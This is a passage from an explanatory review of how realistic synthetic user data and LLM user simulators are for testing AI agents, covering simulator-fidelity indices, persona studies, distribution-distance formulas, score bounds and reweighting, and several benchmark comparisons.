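| Information pattern | Order numbers, emails and similar details per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
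| Clarification | Turns expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Error reaction | Turns that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human customer typed only those, and later answered a question about the order with "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in complete sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and thanked the agent. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

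To score a simulator, Zhou and colleagues compare its value M on each measure with the human value H:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For GPT-4o's politeness, this is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Averaging the measures within each dimension gives D1 to D4, which go into the User-Sim Index:

User-Sim Index = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

ECE is the average difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7. The widest gap was in communication style, where people scored 87.4 and no simulator got above 60.8.

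The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time, presumably because they were more cooperative and supplied the details at once. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The success rates are somewhat uncertain, because people rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic check had failed.

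The study's design limits what it can show about individuality. Participants played assigned roles, and someone paid to ask for a refund may give up sooner or stay calmer than someone who is owed one. The index also compares populations, so a simulator could get a perfect score on the four behavioural dimensions by giving every customer the same average mixture of short turns, polite turns and doubts. The 495 conversations came from 451 people, so most must have taken part only once, and the data can't separate a person's habits from their mood that day.

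Such averages can hide differences between users that affect an agent's success. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had each participant do four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after they accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Estimates of the agent's success based on simulated customers were off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria, however, didn't differ significantly from one another or from Americans of the same age.

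### Many replies to one post

A Stanford project on simulating users gives an example of what models leave out. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe asking a model to comment on a Reddit post about whether social media and politics are ruining people's lives. The model first answered that social media is fine in moderation. With a more careful prompt, it took a side but gave much the same reasons over many attempts.

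The real replies went in other directions. Some people mocked the post. One analysed why Reddit was becoming political. Another disagreed, saying that ignoring politics is a privilege many people don't have, and another agreed, saying that downvoting distorts what users see. These people differed in what they took the question to be about, as well as in their opinions.

Wu and Khatua also trained one simulator on about 10,000 synthetic replies and another on about 10,000 real ones, rewarding each for producing replies similar to its targets. The reward rose steadily on the synthetic data but hardly changed on the real data, so a team with only synthetic data would have thought its method was working.

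To find out why, they measured how predictable human and AI-written replies were to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Replies written by GPT-4o mini fell in the same narrow, highly predictable range as Qwen's own, even though different companies trained the two models. Human replies were less predictable on average and much more varied in predictability. Mixing text from several models in one corpus, as PROBE does, may therefore add less variety than builders hope.

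The real replies to the post about social media came from different people, so they show how replies vary across a population. It would take many replies from each person to show that the person who replied with mockery usually does so.

### What a longer persona adds

The obvious remedy is to tell the model more about the person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 real people's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and preferences. The model then predicted how the same people would respond in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes.

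| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, and random answers would score 0.629. The correlation measures whether the model ranks people correctly on each outcome. The long persona improved the ranking, but the correlation was still weak at 0.197, and the simulated answers varied less than the human ones for 154 of the 164 outcomes.

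Ahn and colleagues reanalysed these predictions and found that guessing other participants' average answer to each question was slightly more accurate than using the long persona. In the survey with repeated answers, a model given a detailed persona recovered only about a tenth of the stable variation specific to a person and a question, while the person's own earlier answer recovered 58%. The personas probably contained more information than the models extracted. On the 19 new studies, an ordinary statistical regression using the same background records explained about twice as much of people's deviations from the average as the model did, though the regression, unlike the model, could learn from other people's answers to the same question.

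Asking a model directly for human quirks can backfire. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), a model played participants in website tests one persona at a time, and nearly all the personas clicked on the same thing.

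Other evidence favours personas. *Stable Personas* (2026) found that models given different personas described themselves distinctly and consistently, with only 7% of the variance left unexplained, although observers saw less of the persona as a conversation went on. Grounding personas in real writing makes them more coherent. *SYNTHIA* (Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues, 2025) generated life stories from people's posts on the social network Bluesky, and 18% of them contained a contradiction, compared with 63% in an earlier collection of wholly invented stories. The *SYNTHIA* personas also matched the distribution of opinions in one national survey somewhat better, but remained far from the human benchmark. Personas seem able to keep invented people consistent and distinct from one another, but are much worse at making an invented person resemble a particular real one.

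### Training on people's own words

A model may fail to reproduce someone's style even when given samples of their writing rather than just a description. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) had a model imitate 50 bloggers from samples of their posts, a written style profile, or samples plus style statistics. A program trained to recognise authors then compared the imitations with the bloggers' real posts. On its similarity scale, two sets of posts by the same blogger averaged 0.756 and sets by different bloggers averaged 0.626. The imitations scored at most 0.508 against the blogger they were imitating, so by this measure they resembled that blogger's writing less than another blogger's posts typically did.

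The imitations differed from one another, and the program could usually identify which ones imitated the same blogger. But even imitations of different bloggers had a similarity of 0.858, higher than the similarity between two sets of posts by the same human. A corpus written this way would vary somewhat from person to person, but only within a narrow range of styles unlike human writing. Sawant used fairly small models, so stronger ones may do better. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a test that included 150 writers from the Enron archive, whose real emails are distinguishable by style.

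Fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, has had mixed results. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that Peng and colleagues had trained on participants' earlier answers. Training raised the spread of the model's answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model then recovered less than half as much of the variation specific to a person and a question as it had before. The total spread was nearly right, but too much of it was assigned to the wrong people, as in the synthetic messages to and from Gwen's circle.

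In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work out a person's stance, emotions and goals before writing a reply. They used 216,000 real responses from 26,000 people and gave the model a profile of each person where the data allowed. The method beat the best alternatives by an average of 16.3%, and 55.9% of 111 participants in a live trial considered its reply mostly similar or nearly identical to their own. But on email threads from Enron, its replies scored only 6.7 out of 100 for agreement with what the person wrote, compared with 5.9 for the best alternative.

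Training on one author at a time looks more promising when there is plenty of text. *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts* (2025) fine-tuned a small model on novelists' works. A classifier trained on real sentences then picked the intended author for 82% of the generated sentences that it classified confidently. Gwen's three-word notes provide much less text than a novelist's books, and a less deliberate style.

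Builders can give invented people stable habits without imitating anyone. A program can choose each person's habits once, such as a typical message length and a private nickname for the accountant, and apply them to every record that person writes. The spread of the typical lengths it chooses determines how much message length varies between people. To choose a realistic spread, the builder needs several weeks of records from many real people. Somebody also has to think of the habits. A language model asked to list a practice manager's quirks might suggest colour-coded folders, but nothing in that request would lead it to suggest calling an accountant the Undertaker.

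## Measuring the gap and its effect on scores

A builder who gives invented people stable habits, adds noise and spaces their messages irregularly still has to check whether the corpus has moved closer to real records. This involves measuring both how much the two sets of records differ and how much an agent's score changes from one to the other. The size of the difference need not match the size of the change in score. A synthetic inbox could have far too few links in its emails without affecting the answer to a question about Gwen Tabor's accountant, while a single missing text message would change it.

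### Two measures of distance

In this invented example, researchers sort inboxes by how cluttered they are and test an agent on each kind.

| | Light clutter | Medium clutter | Heavy clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the synthetic corpus | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of real records | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Agent's success rate | 80% | 60% | 30% |

Total variation distance adds up the differences between the shares and halves the sum:

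TV(p, q) = ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|

Here p(x) and q(x) are the shares of category x in the two corpora. The distance in the example is ½ × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.5, so half of the synthetic inboxes would have to change category for the shares to match. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the corpora have no category in common.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each corpus with the average of the two, m(x) = ½ (p(x) + q(x)):

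JS(p, q) = ½ Σₓ p(x) log₂(p(x)/m(x)) + ½ Σₓ q(x) log₂(q(x)/m(x))

The Jensen-Shannon divergence also runs from 0 to 1 and comes to 0.20 in the example. Its advantage is that it reacts more strongly when one corpus lacks something altogether. If 50% of contacts have duplicates in one corpus and 60% in the other, the total variation distance is 0.1, the same as if the shares were 0% and 10%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.007 in the first case and 0.052 in the second. Its small values are easy to underrate, though, because a divergence of 0.02 is compatible with a total variation distance of up to 0.17.

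### A baseline from real people

Neither number means much alone, because real people also differ from one another and samples differ by chance. Two random samples of 200 emails from the same source, sorted into 20 equally common topics, will have a total variation distance of about 0.17 on average.

A baseline corrects for this. Researchers can split real users at random into two groups and measure the distance between them. Only the distance between real and synthetic data beyond that baseline counts as a gap. The split has to be by person, because if one person's emails went into both groups, that person's habits would make the groups look more alike than two groups of different people would. Zhou and colleagues had a baseline of this kind for simulated customers, but most of the comparisons below lack one.

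### From distance to score

An agent's score on a corpus is its success rate on each kind of case, weighted by how common that kind is. If s(x) is the success rate on cases of kind x, then

score = Σₓ p(x) s(x)

The agent in the table scores 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.71 on the synthetic corpus and 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.52 on the real records. Its abilities are the same in both, so the fall of 19 points comes entirely from the mix of cases. Subtracting one score from the other gives

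score_real − score_syn = Σₓ (p_real(x) − p_syn(x)) s(x)

The two scores can't differ by more than the total variation distance, here 0.5. A term in the difference is positive only where a kind of case is more common in the real records. Since no success rate exceeds 1, the positive terms can't add up to more than those extra shares, which sum to the total variation distance. (The formula for the distance halves the sum of the absolute differences in share because the gains for some kinds of case equal the losses for others.) The same argument applies in the other direction.

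The limit is tighter if the agent is about equally good at everything, because only the spread between its best and worst success rates matters:

|score_real − score_syn| ≤ (highest s − lowest s) × TV

For the agent in the table, this gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, not far above the actual 0.19. If the distance were no more than 0.5, an agent whose success rates all lay between 0.90 and 0.95 could gain or lose at most 2.5 points.

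The derivation assumes that s(x) is the same in both corpora, so that a heavily cluttered synthetic inbox is as hard as a heavily cluttered real one. If the synthetic clutter is all newsletters while the real clutter includes messages about somebody else's accountant, the agent might succeed in only 10% of the real heavy cases. Its real score would then be 0.44, even though the distance between the shares would still be 0.5. Finer categories reduce this problem, but if every inbox is its own category, the two corpora have no categories in common, so the distance is 1 and the limit allows any score. A useful measurement needs categories broad enough to contain cases from both corpora and narrow enough that the cases within each are about equally hard.

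Many users of a test care less about an agent's exact score than about which of two agents is better. If one agent is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, no mix of cases can reverse their order. Otherwise, the order may depend on the mix. Suppose a second agent succeeds in 70% of light cases, 60% of medium ones and 45% of heavy ones. It scores 0.655 on the synthetic corpus, behind the first agent's 0.71, but 0.56 on the real records, ahead of the first agent's 0.52.

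### Correcting the mix

If researchers know the real shares, they can correct the score without collecting any real inboxes for the test. Each synthetic case gets the weight

w(x) = p_real(x) / p_syn(x)

In the example, light cases get a weight of about 0.29 (0.2/0.7), medium cases 2 and heavy cases 4. Of 1,000 synthetic cases, the agent solves 560 light, 120 medium and 30 heavy ones. After weighting, these count as 160, 240 and 120, for a total of 520 out of 1,000, which is the correct real score. Weighting makes the score less precise, because 100 heavy cases now determine 40% of the result. By the usual rule of thumb, the 1,000 weighted cases give about as much precision as 400 unweighted ones.

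Reweighting fails when the synthetic corpus lacks a kind of case, because the formula then divides by zero. If the corpus had no heavily cluttered inboxes, researchers would know how the agent does on only 60% of real cases, and its real score could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.80. This is a serious limitation for personal records, where much of what is missing is idiosyncratic. If nobody in the corpus uses private nicknames, reweighting can't show how an agent would cope with a user who calls their accountant the Undertaker. Reweighting also assumes that synthetic cases are as hard as real ones in the same category. If synthetic cluttered inboxes are easier than real ones, counting each of them four times doesn't correct for the difference.

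### Damaging a benchmark on purpose

Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, offer the most systematic set of measures for agent tests. (They are a different group from the makers of PersonaTrace, WildAWM and AgentNoiseBench.) They compare collections of worked examples, each containing a user's instructions, the correct tool calls and usually a final answer, and they measure three properties:

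- Validity is the share of examples in which the supposedly correct tool calls or answer accomplish the task. A small language model judges this by default. On 100 examples its agreement with people was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- Fidelity is closeness to the real examples. It includes total variation distances for categories such as the city a user asks about or the tools an agent calls. It also includes precision, the share of synthetic examples that closely resemble some real one, and recall, the share of real examples that closely resemble some synthetic one.
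- Diversity is variety within the synthetic set. One measure, the Vendi score, works roughly as a count of distinct examples: it is 1 if all are identical and equals the size of the set if none resembles another.

Fidelity also covers how using synthetic data affects agents' scores. Task difficulty difference is the absolute difference between an agent's success rates on real and synthetic tasks, averaged over several agents. Rank correlation compares how the agents rank on the two sets of tasks and is 1 if the rankings are the same.

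To test these measures, Wang and colleagues used three existing benchmarks as the "real" data and damaged them in controlled ways. T1 has 225 conversations about tourist attractions, BFCL has 200 sequences of requests for tools such as file systems and travel booking, and ACP has 260 yes-or-no questions about planning. In one version, they masked some words and had a language model fill the blanks. In others, they repeated one example many times, generated new examples from a few old ones or from none, or replaced correct tool calls and answers with wrong ones.

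The measures mostly responded as they should, but the results show that a single measure isn't enough. With 90% of the words in T1 masked, the precision of the answers fell from 1 to 0.24, but the Vendi score of the instructions rose from 9.8 to 25 because the rewritten conversations became more varied as they drifted away from the originals. When one conversation filled all of T1, the precision of the answers was 0.992 and recall was 0.004. Individual examples from such a corpus would pass inspection even though the corpus covered almost nothing. Reweighting also fails when recall is low.

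In one example, the researchers removed most of the T1 conversations about four types of attraction and then tried to restore the variety. Swapping keywords, such as "art" for "sporting", raised the combined diversity score from 0.48 to 0.65 but lowered validity from 1.0 to 0.82, because an assistant might still ask about museums. Generating new conversations with GPT-4o mini raised diversity to 0.70, close to the original 0.72, with validity at 0.99.

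The effect on agents' scores was much less orderly:

| Altered benchmark | Closeness to the original | Average difference in success | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACP, one question repeated throughout | No variety left | 45.5 points | 1.0 |
| T1, generated without examples | 4% of answers resemble an original | 3.3 points | 0.5 |
| BFCL, no words masked | Identical on every distance reported | 14.6 points | 1.0 |

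In ACP, a test consisting of one question ranked the agents correctly, but its estimates of their success were off by 45 points on average, so a preserved ranking can mean little. In T1, the generated tasks had little in common with the originals but happened to be about equally hard, so similar scores are weak evidence of similar records. In BFCL, success differed by 14.6 points although nothing measurable had changed, presumably because of randomness in the agents, the judge or some regenerated part of the examples. That figure is a kind of noise floor. The BFCL versions that a model generated from zero to five examples differed by 12 to 18 points, which is hard to distinguish from no change.

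The rank correlations are based on only three agents, all small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Three agents can be ranked in only six orders, so if the order on the synthetic tasks were random, the correlation would be 1.0 one time in six and at least 0.5 half the time.

The synthetic tasks were not always easier. Wang and colleagues also generated T1 conversations with NeMo, NVIDIA's commercial tool for synthetic data. The table gives success rates with Nemotron, one of the models behind NeMo, at two sampling temperatures.

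| Tasks | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original T1 | 100% | 64% | 96% |
| Nemotron, temperature 0.1 | 100% | 56% | 64% |
| Nemotron, temperature 0.5 | 100% | 32% | 30% |

The third agent went from 32 points ahead of the second to slightly behind it. Some of the drop may come from wrong reference answers, since a language model also wrote those. Still, synthetic tests may not always inflate agents' scores, so routinely correcting the scores downwards is risky.

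These tests show how the measures behave when the damage is known, but not how far any synthetic inbox is from a real one, because T1, BFCL and ACP are benchmarks, not logs of users' lives. The damage also doesn't include anything like a badly migrated contact list or a private abbreviation. The framework could accept real personal records in place of the benchmarks if someone had them.

### Browsing sessions and screen time

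A few studies compare synthetic personal records with real behaviour. *PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a web agent can use someone's browsing history to carry out requests such as "Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy". The histories belong to 200 invented people. A language model chose websites to suit each person, and an agent then browsed the live sites as that person.

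The researchers compared the synthetic sessions with 443,652 sessions of real online shoppers, published by the search company Coveo. The median session had 9 events in the synthetic data (interquartile range 5 to 16) and 8 in the real data (4 to 18). Synthetic sessions returned to a page already seen 73.4% of the time, compared with 71.1% for the shoppers. Over whole histories, 68.2% of the synthetic page visits were revisits, which falls within the rough baseline of 58% to 81% from earlier studies of real users.

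This is good evidence that browsing real websites gives a session a realistic shape. The sites also added clutter. People, and agents imitating them, mostly click on search buttons, menus and cookie banners, so a simple rule that takes a person's most frequent interaction as their preference was right for only 6.9% of single-site requests.

The comparison covers only two properties of a session, and the researchers removed single-click visits from the real data because every synthetic session has a purpose. Aimless visits are part of a real history, and an agent has to learn to ignore them. The comparison also leaves out timing, which is artificial in the synthetic data. The program drew the gap between successive actions uniformly from 3 to 15 seconds. These gaps have a burstiness *B* of about −0.44, so they are more regular than a Poisson process. The invented users' preferences are also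 too regular. A user who has chosen mysteries on a library site never browses another genre there. Yang and colleagues didn't run their agents on real people's histories, so the effect on scores is unknown.

Synthetic data can also match real data in its totals but not in the order of events within a session. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) compared ten human, reconstructed and synthetic collections of counselling conversations. It found that synthetic conversations could match the real ones in the patient's final emotional state but differed substantially in how the recovery unfolded. Changing the prompts brought the outcome and its timing closer to real data, but not necessarily the way each turn responded to the last.

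Phone logs written directly by a chatbot fare worse than PersonaTrail's sessions. In *Synthetic Data Generation for Screen Time and App Usage*, Krüger, Sachdeva and Sobolev (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o for one day of a person's app use, with a start time and duration for each entry. They used a short prompt and a long one that the model had written, each with and without a real day's log as an example, and ran each version twice. They compared the eight datasets with three days of logs from one person's Samsung phone, recorded in April 2025.

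- The real log contained 33 apps, while the synthetic ones had between 9 and 18.
- With the real day as an example, the five most used apps were always exactly the same as in that day. Without it, at most three of the five matched.
- The long prompt with an example produced the only realistic mix of short and long uses, but in both attempts the person never slept.
- One attempt with the short prompt and an example predicted 42 hours of use in a day.
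- None of the datasets that the researchers could check matched the gaps between entries. The real gaps were spread fairly evenly between 1 and 100 seconds, while most synthetic ones clustered around 100 or 1,000 seconds.

No prompt met all the criteria for realism, and fixing one property tended to break another. Including an example from a real phone improved the choice of apps but could lead the model to copy the example. Whether the gaps between entries looked realistic also depended on the time scale. In one dataset, the gaps looked wrong until the researchers merged entries less than a minute apart into sessions. This coarser timing may be realistic enough for testing an assistant that only needs to know when someone is busy.

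But data from one phone can't show how unusual 18 apps or a different top five would be for another person. The 42-hour day is an error for any owner, but some of the other differences might be normal variation between people. ChatGPT-4o is also an old model by now, and Krüger and colleagues asked it for the whole day in one reply, without the stages that serious generators use.

### Real calls and generated calls

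A study of contact centres, where staff handle customers' phone calls, measured both the records and their usefulness. Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2025), in *Why Synthetic Isn’t Real Yet*, had language models write transcripts to match real calls in English, Spanish, French and Canadian French. The models received a summary of each call, the order of its topics and a form on which someone had assessed the agent (here a human employee). The researchers tried five ways of generating the transcripts and compared real and synthetic calls on 17 traits. These are some of the differences:

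| Trait | Real calls | Synthetic calls |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with disfluencies in the interaction | 15–30% | 1–6% |
| Turns with positive sentiment | 5–6% | 15–25% |
| Turns in formal language | 15–20% | 40–50% |
| Calls with excellent coherence | 50–60% | nearly 90% |

The real employees also spent more of their turns listening, while the synthetic ones kept explaining a process or offering a solution. The synthetic calls are tidy in much the same way as synthetic email, although phone calls have kinds of noise that email lacks, such as speech-recognition errors.

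For each trait, Devanathan and colleagues report a Jensen-Shannon divergence and a significance test, and they count a synthetic trait as realistic if the test finds no significant difference. The test is a poor substitute for a baseline because its result depends mostly on the amount of data. In the English results, one method had a divergence of only 0.003 for the types of question people asked, but the difference was highly significant. Another had a divergence of 0.206 for how customers' emotions developed, and the difference was not significant. The first comparison counted a great many individual turns, and the second counted 50 whole calls. Comparing one half of the real calls with the other would have provided a baseline for judging which divergences are large.

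The effect on results is easier to interpret. The researchers tuned prompts for answering questions about calls, such as whether the employee had verified the customer's name. They used either real or synthetic transcripts, with the same questions and correct answers, then tested the prompts on other calls. Across four models, prompts tuned on real transcripts had an average accuracy score of 0.664 out of 1, compared with 0.598 for those tuned on the best synthetic ones. The gap was larger in the other languages than in English. This agrees with ProAgentBench, where real training examples also beat synthetic ones. However, this evidence is about which data developers should use to tune a system, and a corpus that is worse for tuning could still rank finished systems correctly.

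### Where synthetic data gave the same answers

The best evidence that rankings can carry over between synthetic and real data comes from privacy research. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure how well language models can guess details such as a person's age, occupation and location from what they write online. Three of them had already done this with real Reddit users' comments, but couldn't release such sensitive data. The team therefore created SynthPAI, in which 300 invented people, each with a profile and a described writing style, discuss various topics in 103 threads. Humans checked the labels on all 7,823 comments.

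The researchers then repeated the earlier experiments with 18 models. Accuracy was about 10% lower on the synthetic comments than on the real ones, but the drop was consistent and the models' ranking stayed the same. GPT-4 was the most accurate on both, scoring 76% on SynthPAI, and larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. With both kinds of comments, the models could still infer many personal details after a commercial anonymising tool had removed them. The synthetic data therefore led to the same conclusions about which models pose the greater risk and whether such tools are enough.

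This is much stronger evidence than SynAE's because it covers eighteen models rather than three. But the models ranged from small open ones to the best of their time, and a ranking is easier to preserve when the models differ widely in ability.

The accuracy levels carried over less well, and unevenly across attributes. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy for each attribute. The figures for real comments are calculated from the differences the researchers report.

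| Attribute | Real comments | SynthPAI | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 92.8% | −5.0 |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 88.0% | −4.7 |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 79.2% | −12.3 |
| Location | 80.2% | 80.0% | −0.2 |
| Age | 78.3% | 69.4% | −8.9 |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 73.9% | +2.3 |
| Income | 70.9% | 66.7% | −4.2 |
| Education | 67.8% | 73.0% | +5.2 |

A plain average of the differences is −3.5 points, much smaller than the overall drop of about 10%. This suggests that the two datasets also contain different mixes of attributes, which reweighting can correct. Yukhymenko and colleagues instead attribute the lower accuracy to a design choice that made the synthetic test harder than the real one. Real people sometimes state their age, income and location outright in a single post, but the researchers had told their invented people not to, because such cases are trivial.

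Forty participants judged whether single comments were real or from SynthPAI, and they were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance. But they called 81% of all the comments human, including 79% of the synthetic ones, so they may not have read them closely. Single comments also can't show what is peculiar about a whole person. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), which used SynthPAI alongside real data, notes that the invented users have fewer and much shorter posts than real Reddit users. SynthPAI was still realistic enough to rank models on this task, but an assistant searching years of someone's messages would be much more likely to detect these differences.

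### When synthetic training data beat real data

*Accelerating Personalization Signal Learning via Synthetic Data*, an Amazon study by Parveen, Kang and colleagues, found synthetic data more useful than real data, at least for training. The researchers trained a model to infer a customer's interests and circumstances from conversations with an assistant, for example that someone prefers environmentally responsible brands. They trained one version on real conversations with identifying details removed and another on conversations between an assistant and invented people, each with a persona of up to 130 attributes. They tested both versions on the same real de-identified conversations.

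Results are percentage-point differences from a larger, untrained model. Precision is the share of inferred facts that were correct and meaningful, and recall measures how much the model inferred of what the conversations revealed about the customer.

| Training of the smaller model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.4 | +4.8 |
| Real conversations, LoRA | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Real conversations, full fine-tuning | +3.0 | +4.9 |
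| Synthetic conversations, LoRA | +3.5 | +4.9 |
| Synthetic conversations, full fine-tuning | +8.0 | +13.0 |

With full fine-tuning, training on the synthetic conversations gave 5 points higher precision and about 8 points higher recall. In a separate check, 115 users reviewed what the model trained on synthetic data had inferred about them and judged more than 85% of it accurate. Their judgments are better evidence than a language model's ratings because the users knew the facts about themselves.

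The real conversations were a weak baseline, though. Full fine-tuning on them left recall almost unchanged from its level without training, and LoRA lowered it. The synthetic conversations were longer, revealed more about the customer and covered 31% more categories of interest. They also came with a written explanation of how each fact followed from the conversation. Training data can be richer and better labelled in these ways without being realistic. The synthetic data also drew on real customers. The model that wrote it was given examples of their de-identified requests, and statistics from the live service determined how often people in the conversations expressed strong or weak, positive or negative feelings.

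As with PersonaTrace, data that is good for training can be poor for testing. If only one customer in a thousand is interested in falconry, including fifty falconers may help a model learn to recognise them, but would give them far too much weight in a test score. Parveen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on real conversations, so their study does not show whether scores or rankings from a synthetic test would have matched those from real conversations.

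## Generating records from real statistics

De-identified requests and statistics from a live service guided the model that wrote the synthetic conversations Parveen and colleagues used successfully. This is an example of anchored generation, in which a builder makes synthetic records under constraints taken from real records but keeps the real ones private. The anchor can be as general as a census table or as specific as a real person's purchases, shown to the model while it writes. A more specific anchor should make the records more realistic, but also more likely to reveal something about a real person.

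### From census tables to observed patterns

*P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) makes minimal use of real statistics. It takes 100 short personas from an NVIDIA collection whose demographics follow the US census, and language models invent the rest. For each persona, the pipeline generates a life-story interview of more than 100 questions and distils it into about 100 hidden facts, such as an illness or a money worry. It then writes messages and calendar entries that hint at these facts, with at least two hints for each. If a second model can't recover the facts from the hints, the pipeline rewrites the hints. It also adds filler, such as errands and reminders. The builder sets the amount of filler, which isn't based on data from anyone's phone.

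The interview copies one from an earlier study, in which researchers questioned 1,052 real Americans and models given the transcripts predicted the same people's survey answers well. Brown and colleagues take that result as support for the method. But in their version, as in PersonaTrace, a model has to invent the individual peculiarities that real people supplied in the earlier study, because a census records so few.

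In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026; not the group that tested digital twins) studied real accounts before generating synthetic ones. Their benchmark, SopriBench, measures how much a stranger can infer about someone from public posts. Annotators reduced 318 accounts on Instagram and the Chinese platform Rednote, with 11,243 posts in total, to structured fields: the occasion for a post, where a revealing clue appeared (a ticket, a work badge, a map), and how clues in separate posts combined. A language model received samples of these fields, with instructions not to copy anyone, and invented 50 users with ten posts each. For instance, if the sampled pattern is a commute, the model spreads the clues to a location over several posts.

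This kind of anchor could preserve individual peculiarities in a general form. An annotator who read Gwen Tabor's notes might record "private nickname for a professional, shared with a sister". A model could then invent a different nickname for a different accountant, a detail it would be unlikely to produce unprompted. But annotators record only what fits their form, and this form was about leaks of private information.

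The patterns are also of little use for judging how common anything is, because Peng and colleagues found the accounts by searching for tags such as "boarding pass" and "payslip". They state that SopriBench isn't meant to estimate how often people leak information. In a user study with 104 valid responses, participants rated the invented profiles between 3.48 and 3.94 out of 5 for authenticity and did no better than guessing at telling the synthetic images from real ones.

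### Real notes as examples of style

Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, had access to a private archive of 63,142 notes that staff at an American housing agency wrote about 1,682 clients. In November 2026 they published 3,137 synthetic notes about 87 invented clients.

Almost all of the pipeline runs on the researchers' own machines. A local model turns each redacted note into a form with 40 fields, such as housing status, services provided and next steps. From these forms the researchers estimate how often each value occurs and how values change from one note to the next, and a program uses the estimates to sample an invented client's history. An external model, GPT-5.2, then writes the notes. It receives the invented facts, the client's earlier notes and, as a guide to style, six real notes with the identifying details removed,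 which rotate through a pool of 146.

Even though the program learned its rates from real notes, the sampled facts don't always follow them:

| The note records | Real notes | Synthetic notes |
|---|---|---|
| A service provided | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| A problem the client has | 57.9% | 60.5% |
| Contact with a third party | 42.0% | 6.9% |
| A next step | 42.2% | 16.4% |
| An obstacle | 17.9% | 9.1% |

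These losses happened before GPT-5.2 wrote anything. They affect the mentions of landlords, relatives and pending tasks that link one note to another, and a test of an assistant's memory would depend on those mentions.

In other respects the notes are fairly close to the originals. Lin and colleagues sorted sentences into 12 kinds, such as a referral or a client's response. The mix of kinds in the synthetic notes had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.018 from the real mix, compared with 0.074 when GPT-5.2 wrote notes from a one-line scenario without facts or examples. But a simple classifier, shown one real and one synthetic note, would rank them correctly about 97% of the time, and 82% of the time if it used only surface features such as punctuation and capital letters. Eight social workers, who each judged three notes, did worse, with 15 correct answers out of 24. Seven of them mistook a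 73-word synthetic note for a real one, apparently because they expected AI to be wordy and polished.

The synthetic clients also represent too little of the range of real clients. Among clients with several notes, only 4.3% of the real ones have a synthetic client with a similar history, as measured by features of those histories. With a random sample of real clients of the same size, 18.6% of the remaining real clients have a close match. The pipeline doesn't model individual caseworkers either. Because the examples in the style anchor rotate, the notes pick up the agency's writing habits but not those of any one person.

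The notes worked reasonably well as training data. When tested on real notes, a classifier trained on them to identify a client's most urgent need achieved 83% of the score of one trained on real notes. A classifier trained on notes from one-line scenarios achieved 51%. Most of this lead came from having more notes, since the figures were 56% and 51% when both kinds of training set had 162 notes.

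### Checking for copied text

A model that is shown real notes may repeat them. Lin and colleagues compared every synthetic note with the real notes used as examples for it, and the longest shared run was eight words. They also searched the entire real archive for the 210,039 distinct ten-word sequences in the synthetic notes and found thirteen of them.

Lin and colleagues describe all thirteen sequences as boilerplate, and most are, such as messages about returning a call. But two overlapping sequences contain the phrase "bus pass to get back to his camp", and each matches a single real note. The phrase doesn't identify anyone on its own, and GPT-5.2 may well have produced it independently, but it is a detail from somebody's life. Distinguishing a stock phrase from a personal one is a matter of judgement.

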